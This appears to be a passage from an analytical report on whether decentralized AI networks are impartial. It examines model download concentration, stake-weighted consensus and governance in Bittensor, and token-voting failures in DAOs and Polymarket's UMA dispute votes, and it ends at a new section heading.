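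Counting publishers can greatly overstate the variety of views available. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's market share and adding up the squares, so a monopoly scores 1. If ten publishers each had a tenth of the downloads but all had repackaged the same base model, the score would be 0.1 by publisher and 1 by base model. In some of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues account for this by crediting each download of a copy to the model it was made from.

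Their figures cover every kind of model on the site, and text generators made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025, so the shares for chatbots alone could be quite different. Downloads also measure use imperfectly, since one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. The data end in August 2025, before the release of most of the models Ozerov tested.

Even the base models may resemble one another, because separately built models often give similar answers. If so, users' choice would grow more slowly than the number of base models on the site.

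### Many slanted models or one impartial model

Suppose one model leans +0.3 on a contested question and its rival leans −0.3, where zero is even-handed. If half of all users choose each, the average lean across users is zero, but every user gets answers that lean by 0.3. People will probably tend to pick the model that agrees with them, so the other side's arguments may be least likely to reach the people who most need to hear them.

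Even so, a choice of models is valuable because nobody can impose a single slant on everyone if people can easily leave. Users can also ask both models the same question and compare the answers. But the benefit depends on people switching. If 90% keep the first model because it came with their phone or search engine, the average lean is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.24, not much lower than the 0.3 it would be without a rival.

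There appears to be no published figure for how many people change the model they are given. The numbers for R1 1776 give a rough idea of demand for one well-publicized alternative. In November 2025, its Hugging Face page showed 57,030 downloads over the previous month. Other developers had published 11 fine-tuned versions of it, compared with 285 for DeepSeek-R1, including R1 1776 itself. These counts exclude people who used the model through Perplexity's website, and some of the downloads were probably repeated or automated.

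Few people switch by downloading a model, partly because of the hardware required. R1 1776 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each. Holding them in memory would take 56 of the smallest graphics cards that Pluralis accepted for its training run. Half of all downloads from Hugging Face in 2025 were of models with no more than about 406 million weights. Most people who want a large open-weight model will therefore use it through a company that has already chosen the version, the compression and the system prompt.

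## How token holdings steer the Bittensor AI network

Bittensor is the blockchain network through which Covenant AI recruited machines for Covenant-72B. Anyone can offer AI work on it, other members score the work, and the network pays for it with newly issued tokens. Because no company hires or grades the workers, Bittensor is a good test of whether an AI project can do without a single controller. However, each member's scores count in proportion to the tokens backing that member.

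### Subnets, miners and validators

Bittensor has 128 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as writing text, making images or predicting how proteins fold. A subnet's owner sets the task and how it is judged. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) explains that miners do the work and validators score it, and that each subnet can have up to 256 participants. Maymin co-owns a project that runs on the network.

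A validator's influence depends on its stake, which is the number of tokens locked behind it. Delegators can add tokens to a validator's stake in return for part of its income. Suppose a validator has a stake of 1,000 tokens, 100 of them from one delegator, and earns 10 tokens. If it charges an 18% commission, the delegator gets a tenth of the remaining 8.2 tokens, or 0.82. The validator alone decides the scores, which are weighted by its delegators' tokens as well as its own.

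The network issues new TAO, its main token, every 12 seconds. In December 2025 it halved the amount to 0.5 TAO each time, or about 3,600 a day. For years, miners got 41% of each subnet's share, validators and their delegators 41%, and the owner 18%. Since October 2026, according to Bittensor's *Releases*, owners have been able to take up to 33%, as long as miners get at least 33% and validators no more than 50%.

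The network also has to divide new tokens among the subnets. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided the split, as Lui and Sun explain in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025). The Dynamic TAO reform then gave every subnet its own token and let buyers decide the split. Each subnet has a pool that holds both TAO and the subnet's token. The token's price is the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the amount of the subnet's token, and when someone trades, the software keeps the product of the two amounts constant.

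For example, a pool with 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens sets a price of 0.1 TAO per token. If someone adds 100 TAO, they get about 909 subnet tokens, which leaves about 9,091 in the pool and raises the price by 21% to 0.121 TAO. Under the first version of the reform, a higher price brought the subnet more new TAO. From November 2025 the network allocated new TAO based on recent net purchases instead, and in July 2026 it returned to using prices (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*).

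A wealthy holder can therefore raise a subnet's income by buying its token, without having to persuade anyone else that its work is good.

### A consensus rule weighted by stake

Some networks can measure their members' work directly, for instance by testing whether a computer still holds a file. The quality of a summary or a picture is much harder to measure, and validators could give high scores to miners they own. Bittensor limits this with a rule described in its *Yuma Consensus*. For each miner, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and lowers any higher score to that level.

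Suppose three validators hold 60%, 30% and 10% of a subnet's stake and give miner A scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The two smaller validators support 0.8, but they hold only 40% of the stake. All three support a score of at least 0.2, so 0.2 becomes the limit, known as the stake-weighted median. The software then cuts the two higher scores to 0.2, even though two of the three validators thought A's work was good.

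The example needs a second miner, B, to show how this affects the validators' pay. Each validator's scores add up to 1, so the validators who gave A a high score gave B a low one.

| Validator's stake | Score for A | Score for B | Share of validators' pay | Share if all copied the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 79% | 60% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5% | 10% |

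For B, the largest validator's score of 0.8 has the support of 60% of the stake, so it stands. Each miner's total is the sum of the trimmed scores, weighted by stake:

A: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.20

B: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

A gets 0.20/0.76 of the miners' pay, or 26%, and B gets 74%. Without the limit, A would have got 44%.

Validators are paid through the miners they support. A validator's share in a miner, which Bittensor calls a bond, is its stake times its trimmed score, divided by the miner's total across all validators. The largest validator has 60% of the bonds in A and 0.48/0.56, or 86%, of those in B, so it earns 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 86% = 79% of the validators' pay. The dissenters hold 40% of the stake but earn only 21% of the pay, and they could have nearly doubled their income by copying the largest validator.

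These figures assume that the validators repeat their scores until the bonds settle, since each round typically counts for 10% and the previous bonds for 90%. The calculation does not depend on which miner did better work. If the largest validator held 49% of the stake instead of 60%, the other two would set both limits, and A would get 72% of the miners' pay for the same work. Record-weighted medians in federated learning have the same problem when one contributor holds more than half the records.

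The consensus rule does fairly well by Buterin's standard of credible neutrality, because it doesn't favour anyone by name and anyone can read the code. But it fails May's condition of anonymity, because the result can change if two validators with different stakes swap scores.

### What the rule protects against

The rule does stop a minority from paying itself. If validators with 40% of the stake give their own worthless miners top scores, the majority's low scores become the limit. Bittensor presents this as protection for honest validators, but it assumes that the majority of stake is honest and uses "majority" and "honest" interchangeably. The threshold of one half is a setting that subnet owners can't change, according to Bittensor's *kappa*.

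Even an honest majority is less secure when quality is a matter of opinion. In Bittensor's simulations, honest validators started with 60% of the stake and faced a group that tried to enrich itself. If validators on the same side scored alike, the honest side kept its share as long as its miners deserved at least 60% of the total score. When individual scores varied by 40% around their average, that requirement rose to 73%. Scores for answers about abortion or immigration would probably vary widely, so the protection may be weakest on the subjects where people most want impartiality.

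The slow adjustment of bonds is meant to reward validators who find a promising miner early. But under the default *bonds penalty* setting, any part of a score above the stake-weighted median earns no bond. If validators with most of the stake give a new miner zero, the median is zero, and an early supporter earns nothing from that miner until enough of them raise their scores.

Some validators responded to these incentives by copying recent scores instead of evaluating miners. Opentensor, the network's developer, had seen copiers sometimes earn more than honest validators. Its working paper *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, a validator maximizes its pay for a round by reporting the consensus. Condorcet's jury theorem requires independent votes, and copied scores aren't independent, so they add stake to a verdict without adding evidence.

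In a paper, Opentensor proposed that validators submit encrypted scores and reveal them later, once it's too late to copy them. This helps if miners' quality changes between rounds, because old scores go out of date. But it doesn't stop a validator from guessing what scores the largest holders will give. Opentensor also acknowledges that tasks without a checkable answer, such as summarizing a text, need a different solution.

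Bittensor has since announced Null Consensus, an optional system in which the validator with the most stake would determine miners' pay, even if it held far less than half of the stake. As of November 2026, Null Consensus was still listed as an upcoming release.

### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun analysed daily records of stake and pay for all 64 subnets active up to February 12, 2025, covering 121,567 wallets over almost two years. The top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake in the median subnet, and less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake, which is enough to set every limit in the consensus rule.

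Both authors work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, so they have a conflict of interest in assessing Bittensor. But they used public blockchain data that others can check.

The 90% figure somewhat overstates the concentration. Most of the wallets had worked as miners, whose pay doesn't depend on their own stake, so many would hold very little. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%. The sum of the squared shares was 0.089 in the median subnet, about what eleven equal holders would produce. So a small group typically held control, though not always with one dominant wallet. Larger and older subnets tended to be less concentrated.

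The figures count wallets rather than people, which could bias them in either direction. One person with several wallets would look like several smaller holders, but a large validator may represent thousands of delegators, although those delegators don't choose its scores.

Lui and Sun also found that miners' pay correlated 0.50 to 0.80 with their own stake but only 0.10 to 0.30 with their performance. They conclude that Bittensor pays for wealth much more than for quality. The performance finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured performance by the network's own trust score. Bittensor defines trust as the fraction of a miner's total score that remains after trimming. A miner that every validator rates equally badly keeps all of its tiny score, so it gets perfect trust. In the example above, A's trust is 45% (0.20/0.44) only because the largest validator disagreed with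 the others.

Miners' pay may also affect their stake. Maymin notes that miners often put their earnings back into stake, so successful miners would accumulate more of it. The concentration of stake is a more reliable finding than the link between stake and pay, and it matters more for who controls the network.

### Measurements since Dynamic TAO

Lui and Sun's data stop the day before Dynamic TAO took effect, and no one appears to have published a repeat of their analysis since. The newer figures are less complete. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) reports that on July 24, 2026, 48.7% of all TAO ever issued was staked on the root network, which is separate from the individual subnets. Only 77 of the 128 subnets were earning new tokens. Bittensor doesn't give each validator's share of the root stake in the announcement, but it acknowledges that "stake gravitates to size, and size compounds."

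FlowSniper Research (2026) compared 25 top validators and found that four of them led in 91% of subnets, and one alone led in 52%. The ranking appears to measure what delegators earned, not how much stake each validator held, and FlowSniper sells a trading product. Still, delegators seeking the best return would tend to move their tokens to the same few validators.

Those validators may also gain influence over which subnets get money. The July upgrade laid the groundwork for root validators to choose which subnet tokens to hold with their delegators' dividends. FlowSniper Research warned that this would give a few large validators a direct say in which subnets get funded. In August, Bittensor limited any one holding to a sixteenth of a validator's total, which spreads the money over more subnets but doesn't increase the number of people choosing them.

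### Covenant AI's departure

On April 9, 2026, a month after publishing its report on Covenant-72B, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI founder Sam Dare called the network's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie." He said that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that approves upgrades, and that Steeves made changes whenever he liked. The price of TAO fell 15% within two hours.

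Dare accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own channels, and phasing out its infrastructure without consent. Dare also accused Steeves of making large, visible token sales during their disagreements to pressure the company.

Steeves rejected these charges the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he couldn't suspend payments and had no privileges beyond those of ordinary holders. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because the subnets weren't running. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He acknowledged that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the charge about infrastructure meant.

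Both men may be partly right about payments. A subnet's income at the time depended on recent net purchases of its token, so anyone who sold a lot of those tokens could reduce that income without special control over payments. Steeves may have had the same rights as every other holder, but a co-founder with large investments can do much more with those rights.

Steeves did not answer the broader charge about who controls upgrades, and Bittensor's documentation supports much of it. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, changes to the network's software go through the Triumvirate, a shared account with three keys, all belonging to the Opentensor Foundation. The network had no on-chain voting as of mid-2026. The December 2024 edition of *Governance* describes a Senate of leading validators that had to approve proposals by majority, but the developers have since removed the Senate from the software.

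This doesn't prove that Steeves personally controlled the other keyholders. But one foundation held all three keys, and whoever controls upgrades can rewrite the consensus rule, the division of tokens or the voting system. Before the dispute, *Bittensor Roadmap*, a draft of the developers' documentation stored in February 2026, had called the arrangement a "centralized model" that the network needed to replace.

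### Governance reforms in 2026

The proposed replacement also predates the dispute. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*, from a news site that covers Bittensor, described its main parts in February 2026. The version in Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August, works as follows:

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The three members of the Triumvirate have seven days to vote, and two must approve it.
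3. A review body of up to 32 voters then has one to two days to respond. It consists of the 16 largest eligible validators by stake and the owners of the 16 highest-priced subnets that are at least 180 days old.
4. If 75% approve, the change takes effect at once. If 51% object, it fails. Otherwise it takes effect when the time runs out.

Taostats' *Governance* (2026) calls the planned process democratic. It would improve on control by three keys, because people outside the foundation could block a change. But with all 32 seats filled, blocking one would take 17 objections within at most two days, and not voting would count as consent. Ordinary token holders, miners and people who use the network's models would have no vote. Changes to the Triumvirate's membership would also have to pass both stages, so two of its three members would have to approve replacing any of them.

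In May, Steeves said that the new system would arrive over the summer and that the Opentensor Foundation would eventually dissolve, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. On June 11, Taostats reported that the code wasn't finished. The system still wasn't running when Bittensor updated its plan on August 3, and the November release list didn't include its launch. The three keyholders therefore seem to have remained in charge late in the year.

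A June upgrade may have given the Triumvirate a power that Steeves denied having in April. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* reports that after the upgrade, the Triumvirate or a validator could cut off tokens to a subnet that only pretended to do useful work. This power can protect the network from fraud, but using it requires someone to decide which subnets are pretending.

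Bittensor did introduce the other reform that Steeves had promised, on the night Covenant AI left. People can lock a subnet's tokens to build a score called conviction, and whoever has the most can take over a subnet more than a year old. As Arbos explains, a permanent lock reaches about 63% of its full value after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. The first version allowed a takeover once everyone's combined conviction passed 10% of the subnet's tokens. In August, Bittensor changed this to require 18% from a single account.

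If someone permanently locked 25% of the tokens that count, their conviction would reach 18% after about 55 days. They would then become the subnet's owner unless somebody else had more conviction. The current owner has an advantage because their locks count in full immediately. This system makes it harder for a founding team to abandon a subnet and keep collecting its income, but it also lets a rich outsider buy control.

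### What stake can change in a model's answers

Owners decide what validators should reward. A new owner of a subnet that answers questions could tell validators to prefer answers that favour one side of a political dispute, which would give miners a financial reason to supply them. Large validators could have a similar effect by changing how they score. If a validator with 60% of the stake preferred one-sided essays, a miner who wrote balanced ones would get 26% of the pay, like A in the example.

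Token holders had much less room to do this with Covenant-72B, because its validators scored contributors on text prediction rather than opinions. Many other subnets do work with no political content, such as predicting protein structures.

No one appears to have published a test of whether subnets with more concentrated stake produce more slanted answers. Measurements of stake show directly who has power in the network, but they are only indirect evidence of what its models output. They do weaken the argument that a Bittensor model must be more impartial because nobody controls it. A better test would send paired political requests to one subnet before and after a takeover or a large shift in stake, and check whether the answers changed.

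### Stake caps and split wallets

Lui and Sun propose capping how much of any wallet's stake counts. Their preferred cap is the 88th percentile of stake, meaning 88% of wallets hold that much or less. In tests on past data, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a 51% majority from 1–2% to about 20% in the median case. They also tried formulas that give each additional token less weight, such as the logarithm of stake, but these made a takeover only two to three times harder.

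These tests assume holders would keep their tokens in the same wallets after the rule changed. Suppose one holder has 600 tokens and ten others have 40 each, so the large holder has 60%. Capping each wallet at the 88th percentile, which is 40 tokens here, cuts the large holder's share to 40/440, or 9%. But if that holder splits the 600 tokens evenly among 15 wallets, no wallet exceeds the cap and the share returns to 60%.

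Giving extra tokens less weight can increase a large holder's power if the holder splits them among several wallets. If each wallet's vote is the square root of its stake, the large holder's share falls from 60% to 28%. But if the holder splits the tokens among 50 wallets of 12 each, that share rises to 73%. Registration costs and the limited places in a subnet would discourage some splitting, but a rich holder can best afford the fees. Lui and Sun don't test how large holders would respond.

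Another of their proposals would tie miners' pay more closely to trust. The strongest version raised the correlation between trust and pay by up to 0.36. But a miner's trust falls when validators with a minority of the stake rate it more highly than the majority does, so the proposal would lower the pay of miners that the minority prefers.

The planned review body has a weakness similar to that of the stake cap. It allows one seat per account, so a holder with enough tokens could take several seats by splitting the tokens among accounts that each rank in the top 16. Bittensor would have to know which accounts belong to the same person to enforce a limit per person, but it lets people take part anonymously.

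## Voting records and failures of token-governed organizations

Unlike Bittensor, hundreds of blockchain projects have let token holders vote on proposals for years. These projects are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), the kind of body that Clifton and colleagues would put in charge of AI models. Most DAO votes concern fees, budgets or code. The votes most similar to judging an AI model's answers are those in which holders of a token called UMA settle factual disputes on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events.

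### From proposal to execution

A DAO vote starts with a proposal, such as lowering a fee or paying a developer. Many DAOs accept proposals only from people who hold a minimum number of tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains that the most common vote is a yes-or-no choice with one vote per token. Holders can delegate their votes to someone else while keeping their tokens.

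To pass, a proposal usually needs a majority of the votes cast and a quorum, which is a minimum level of support or participation. On the lending platform Compound, the quorum is 400,000 votes, or 4% of the 10 million tokens. One delegate with 450,000 votes could meet the quorum alone, and the proposal would pass unless opponents cast more votes.

If the vote takes place on the blockchain, a program can carry out the result automatically. Many DAOs add a delay, called a timelock, to give people time to react. Others vote on a cheaper website such as Snapshot and rely on someone to carry out the decision. Balietti and colleagues warn that a DAO may not honour such votes. Some DAOs also let a small security team intervene in an emergency.

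These rules treat every token alike, whoever owns it. Like Bittensor's stake-weighted scores, they don't treat every person alike.

### How few voters it takes

Researchers mostly use two measures of concentration. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of voters who together hold more than half of the votes. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone holds the same amount to nearly 1 when one person holds everything. *How Decentralized is the Governance of Blockchain-based Finance* (2021) gives the formula for *n* holders, ranked from smallest to largest, where holder *i* has xᵢ tokens:

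G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n × Σ xᵢ)

Suppose four people hold 1, 1, 2 and 16 tokens. The Gini coefficient is 46/80, or 0.575, and the Nakamoto coefficient is 1 because the largest holder has a majority. If 100 people then open accounts and leave them empty, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.98, although nobody has gained or lost a vote. The Nakamoto coefficient is still 1. DAOs have many nearly empty accounts, so the Nakamoto coefficient is the better guide to who can win a vote.

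*Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch et al., 2022) found that 8 delegates held a majority of the votes in Compound, 11 in the trading platform Uniswap and 18 in ENS, which manages blockchain domain names. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger et al., 2023) studied a wider group of DAOs and found that three or fewer delegates held a majority in half of them. In *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), the number of delegates needed for a majority had risen to 13 in Compound and 16 in Uniswap but had fallen to one in ENS. Some of the change in ENS may come from differences in how the studies counted delegated votes.

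Voting power is even more concentrated in the broadest recent sample. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) started from every organization listed on the voting website Tally instead of choosing well-known ones. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest held about 98%. The largest delegate could meet the quorum alone in about two-thirds of the 38 DAOs for which the quorum could be checked. Madhwal and colleagues note that this doesn't prove anyone has captured these DAOs. However, it means that meeting the quorum often doesn't guarantee that more than one person took part.

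Turnout in token-governed organizations is usually low. Balietti and colleagues cite an average of 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) reports that richer token holders also tend to vote more often. This makes the active voters even less representative of the membership.

Low turnout isn't inevitable, though. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports average participation of about 64% among DAOs on a blockchain called the Internet Computer, measured by voting power rather than number of people. Holders there lock up tokens to vote and can automatically follow another voter's choices.

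### Three failures and the rules behind them

The digital-currency project Beanstalk weighted votes by the tokens people held when they voted. It also let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately, as long as the proposal had been public for a day. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The attacker used the money to get more than two-thirds of the votes, approved a proposal to hand over Beanstalk's reserves and repaid the loan. The project lost about $182 million. Counting only tokens that people held before voting opened would have prevented this, because nobody can keep a flash loan that long.

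That repair doesn't stop someone who really owns the tokens. In February 2022, a member of a small DAO called Build Finance proposed taking control of the contract that issued its tokens. The proposal passed because too few others voted against it, and the member then issued more tokens and drained the DAO's trading pools. The DAO's mistake was to let an ordinary vote decide who controlled everything, with no higher threshold and hardly anyone paying attention.

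Compound's 2024 vote is more ambiguous. A large holder known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys proposed moving 499,000 of the DAO's tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product that the group ran. After earlier versions failed, the proposal passed in July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. The winning votes represented less than 7% of all Compound tokens but were well above the quorum. Critics called it an attack, although nobody had broken a rule. The group dropped the plan within days in a compromise over a different way to reward token holders. Compound's rules allowed large holders to vote in their own interest, although the system relied on them to act in the platform's.

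Token voting can also hold insiders to account, as advocates of DAOs hope. In 2023, the foundation behind the Ethereum network Arbitrum asked token holders to approve a package that gave it 750 million tokens, then worth about $1 billion. Holders learned that it had already begun to use some of them, and about three-quarters of the votes went against the package. The foundation then submitted separate proposals that included a budget and limits on how quickly it could spend. But these voters had a clear common interest in protecting the treasury, and people with opposite politics may not have a common interest when they judge a chatbot's answers.

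### Token holders as judges on Polymarket

Polymarket needs someone to decide what happened before it can pay the winners. A proposer submits an answer with a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody objects within a short period, usually two hours. A first objection normally leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to holders of the UMA token. They get one vote for each token they have locked, and they have 48 to 96 hours to decide. They vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to voters on the winning side.

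UMA's system seems to work well for routine mistakes. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the disputes they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer too early. By mid-2025, UMA holders had settled thousands of disputes without incident, according to DL News.

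The penalty is meant to encourage honest voting, but like Bittensor's pay rule, it punishes voters for being in the minority, whether or not they are wrong. If voters expect a few large holders to back a false answer, voting for that answer is safest. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) compares this to Keynes's beauty contest, in which judges win by guessing the other judges' favourite. According to the paper, the five largest UMA wallets account for 45.6% of votes and the 13 largest for more than 65%, which is enough to pass a decision.

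### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, about $7 million in trades on Polymarket depended on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. There was no qualifying agreement, but someone proposed "Yes" as the answer, and UMA token holders upheld it in a vote after it was challenged. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025) reports that the market's estimate of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25. Press reports at the time attributed about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes, to one holder with three accounts.

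A quarter isn't a majority, so other voters must have voted the same way. Some may have misread the question, and others may have copied the large holder to avoid the penalty. The published vote totals don't distinguish between these motives. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* quotes Polymarket's admission that the market "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification." Polymarket had told users it was too early for an answer. It called the situation unprecedented but refused refunds because, in its view, "this wasn't a market failure".

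Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to UMA's rule that the winning vote is by definition the correct answer. Under that rule, nobody is responsible for checking the vote against the evidence. The losing traders had nowhere to appeal, even though everyone could see that there was no deal.

### Zelensky's suit

The dispute that summer was over what counts as a suit. Polymarket users had bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear one before July 2025. In late June he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news organizations called a suit. Polymarket added a note saying there was no consensus among credible reports that he had worn one.

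UMA holders voted on three disputes about the market. The answers that counted against "Yes" received 92.74%, 93.76% and 93.25% of the votes, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market closed as "No" on July 8, after $242 million in trading.

Unlike the minerals vote, the suit vote had a reasonable defence. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that UMA holders had already decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, so they could claim to be following precedent. Traders who had read the news reports were still angry and accused large holders of manipulating the result.

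The lopsided vote doesn't settle who was right, because votes from a few wallets that usually agree add little independent evidence and the penalty discourages dissent. The same is true of a vote on whether a chatbot's answer about abortion is "balanced", a word at least as open to interpretation as "suit".

### Who the voters are and what they hold

DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes a Bloomberg analysis in which nine wallets supplied about half of all the UMA tokens used to vote on Polymarket disputes over three years. These wallets essentially always voted together and won, and a bloc with half of the votes would be expected to win most of the time.

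The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

Devor (2026), in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, reports a higher rate. In 36 (72%) of 50 randomly sampled markets that had gone to a vote, some voters had bets on the market they were judging, and all of those voters supported the side they had bet on. The difference between 72% and one in five is too large to be chance, so it probably comes from different periods or methods.

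People who vote for their own bet may be sincere, since someone who believes the answer is "No" will both bet on "No" and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that these votes hadn't changed any outcomes. Courts, however, remove a judge who has money at stake in a case without waiting to see how the judge rules. Polymarket argued that the penalty deters false votes whatever else a voter owns, but that depends on the amounts. If a losing vote costs 1% of a $100,000 stake, a voter risks $1,000, which is a weak deterrent to someone with a $50,000 bet.

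UMA's security also depends on its token's price. In May 2026, all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million. Liu and colleagues' condition for a secure vote is that controlling it requires a stake worth at least as much as the possible gain from a false result. A single large market can attract several times $46 million in trades. Trading volume overstates the money at risk when the market resolves, because people can trade the same position many times, but the margin of safety still looks thin.

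### What Polymarket and UMA changed

In August 2025, UMA holders approved a new contract that lets Polymarket decide who may propose answers, how large a deposit they need and how long others have to object. Anyone can still dispute an answer. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. By November, 177 addresses were on the approved list.

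Limiting proposals to approved addresses was a sensible fix for early and careless ones, but it worked by making the system less open. Polymarket Guide's *What Changed?* calls the result "a centralized council of proposers." Critics also complained that most of the approved addresses belonged to bots or to people at Polymarket and Risk Labs, UMA's developer.

The contract didn't change who votes, so it couldn't have prevented the minerals result. It also didn't keep the number of disputes down for long. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier, partly because Polymarket had grown. In June, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) described another dispute about a word, this time whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. A lawsuit the following month alleged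 that the whole process was open to manipulation, according to *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026).

Polymarket also has a lot of influence over votes it doesn't cast. One market asked whether Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, and a voter with about 10% of the votes announced support for "Yes". Polymarket then declared that credible reports did not agree, and dozens of voters switched to "No", which won.

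Such guidance is common. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators, most issued after the market opened but before anyone proposed an answer. Whoever writes and interprets the question may influence the result more than the voters do. An AI company that let the public vote on its model's behavior would have the same influence if it kept the right to interpret the rules.

### Proposed repairs and the need for identity

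Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone pay a deposit to appeal a token holder vote to a trusted reviewer. Token holders would still settle ordinary disputes. If the reviewer found the voters wrong, the voters would lose stake, which would be used to compensate traders. In a simulation using past Polymarket data, under the paper's middle assumption about costs, the rewards needed to attract enough voters were at most about $120 per market in 99% of the cases the system accepted. An appeal would have helped in the minerals case, but it gives a trusted authority the final decision, so the system would be only as impartial as its reviewer.

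Other fixes change how much each person's vote counts. In quadratic voting, members get a budget of credits, and casting *v* votes on one question takes *v*² credits. Suppose three members mildly favour a proposal and each spend 4 credits on two votes, for six votes in all. A fourth member, whom the proposal would badly hurt, spends 64 credits on eight votes and defeats it. Under simple majority rule, the proposal would have passed three to one, however much the fourth member had to lose.

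This can protect minorities in decisions about budgets or rules. It is much less suitable for judging facts, because the people who care most about the answer may be those with the largest bets.

Quadratic voting is as vulnerable to split accounts as the square-root formula for Bittensor stake. With 100 credits, one account can buy ten votes, but 100 accounts with one credit each can buy 100. One person, one vote is just as vulnerable to these Sybil attacks, so both systems need to verify that each voter has only one account. A DAO can require identity documents, iris scans or introductions from existing members, but somebody has to run these checks, and each of them excludes some people. Documents and scans can also discourage people who want to vote anonymously on a sensitive subject.

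Delegation needs no new identity system and can raise turnout, since busy holders can rely on someone who follows the issues. But it also produced many of the large blocs that Madhwal and colleagues measured. In UMA, a startup called UMA.rocks has a committee that votes on behalf of people who pool their tokens. *Strange Judges* puts UMA.rocks's share of votes in recent disputes at around 8%. A committee could study the evidence more carefully than thousands of casual voters, but one mistake or conflict of interest would affect all the votes it holds.

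### DAOs that have governed a model

Few DAOs have decided anything about an AI model's output. The clearest example of one that has is Botto, an image-making system that the artist Mario Klingemann and a team of developers launched in 2021. Each week, people who lock up its token vote on 350 images the system has made. The winning image goes to auction, and the votes help train a "taste model" that selects images for later ballots.

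Botto's voters therefore steer a model through a process much like preference feedback. They vote for the pictures they like, so there is no reason for the results to be even-handed between artistic styles, and a popular style may appear more often in later ballots because it won earlier ones. Botto shows that token voting can shape a model's output week after week, but not that it makes the output more impartial.

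Contributors have had some say over data, too. In 2025, the startups Flower AI and Vana were building Collective-1, a small language model that used private messages people had supplied through Vana. Vana organizes contributors into "data DAOs" and lets them choose how their data may be used. This gives each person control over their own messages, which is different from a group voting on what the model should learn from everyone.

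There appears to be no published case of a DAO voting on how a language model should answer contested political questions, so the evidence from Polymarket is only an analogy, and some of it may not carry over. Raters who judge a chatbot don't usually stand to win or lose thousands of dollars on the verdict. They may still want their own political side to win, and that preference is harder to find in public records than a bet.

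The number of decisions is another obstacle. Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets led to a UMA vote over the previous year. If a chatbot gave a million answers a day and the same share went to a vote, token holders would face 2,100 new votes a day, each lasting at least two days. A DAO would have to vote on general rules or a small sample of answers, and leave the rest to the developers or to another model that applies the rules.

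## Public rule-writing and agreement across opposing groups

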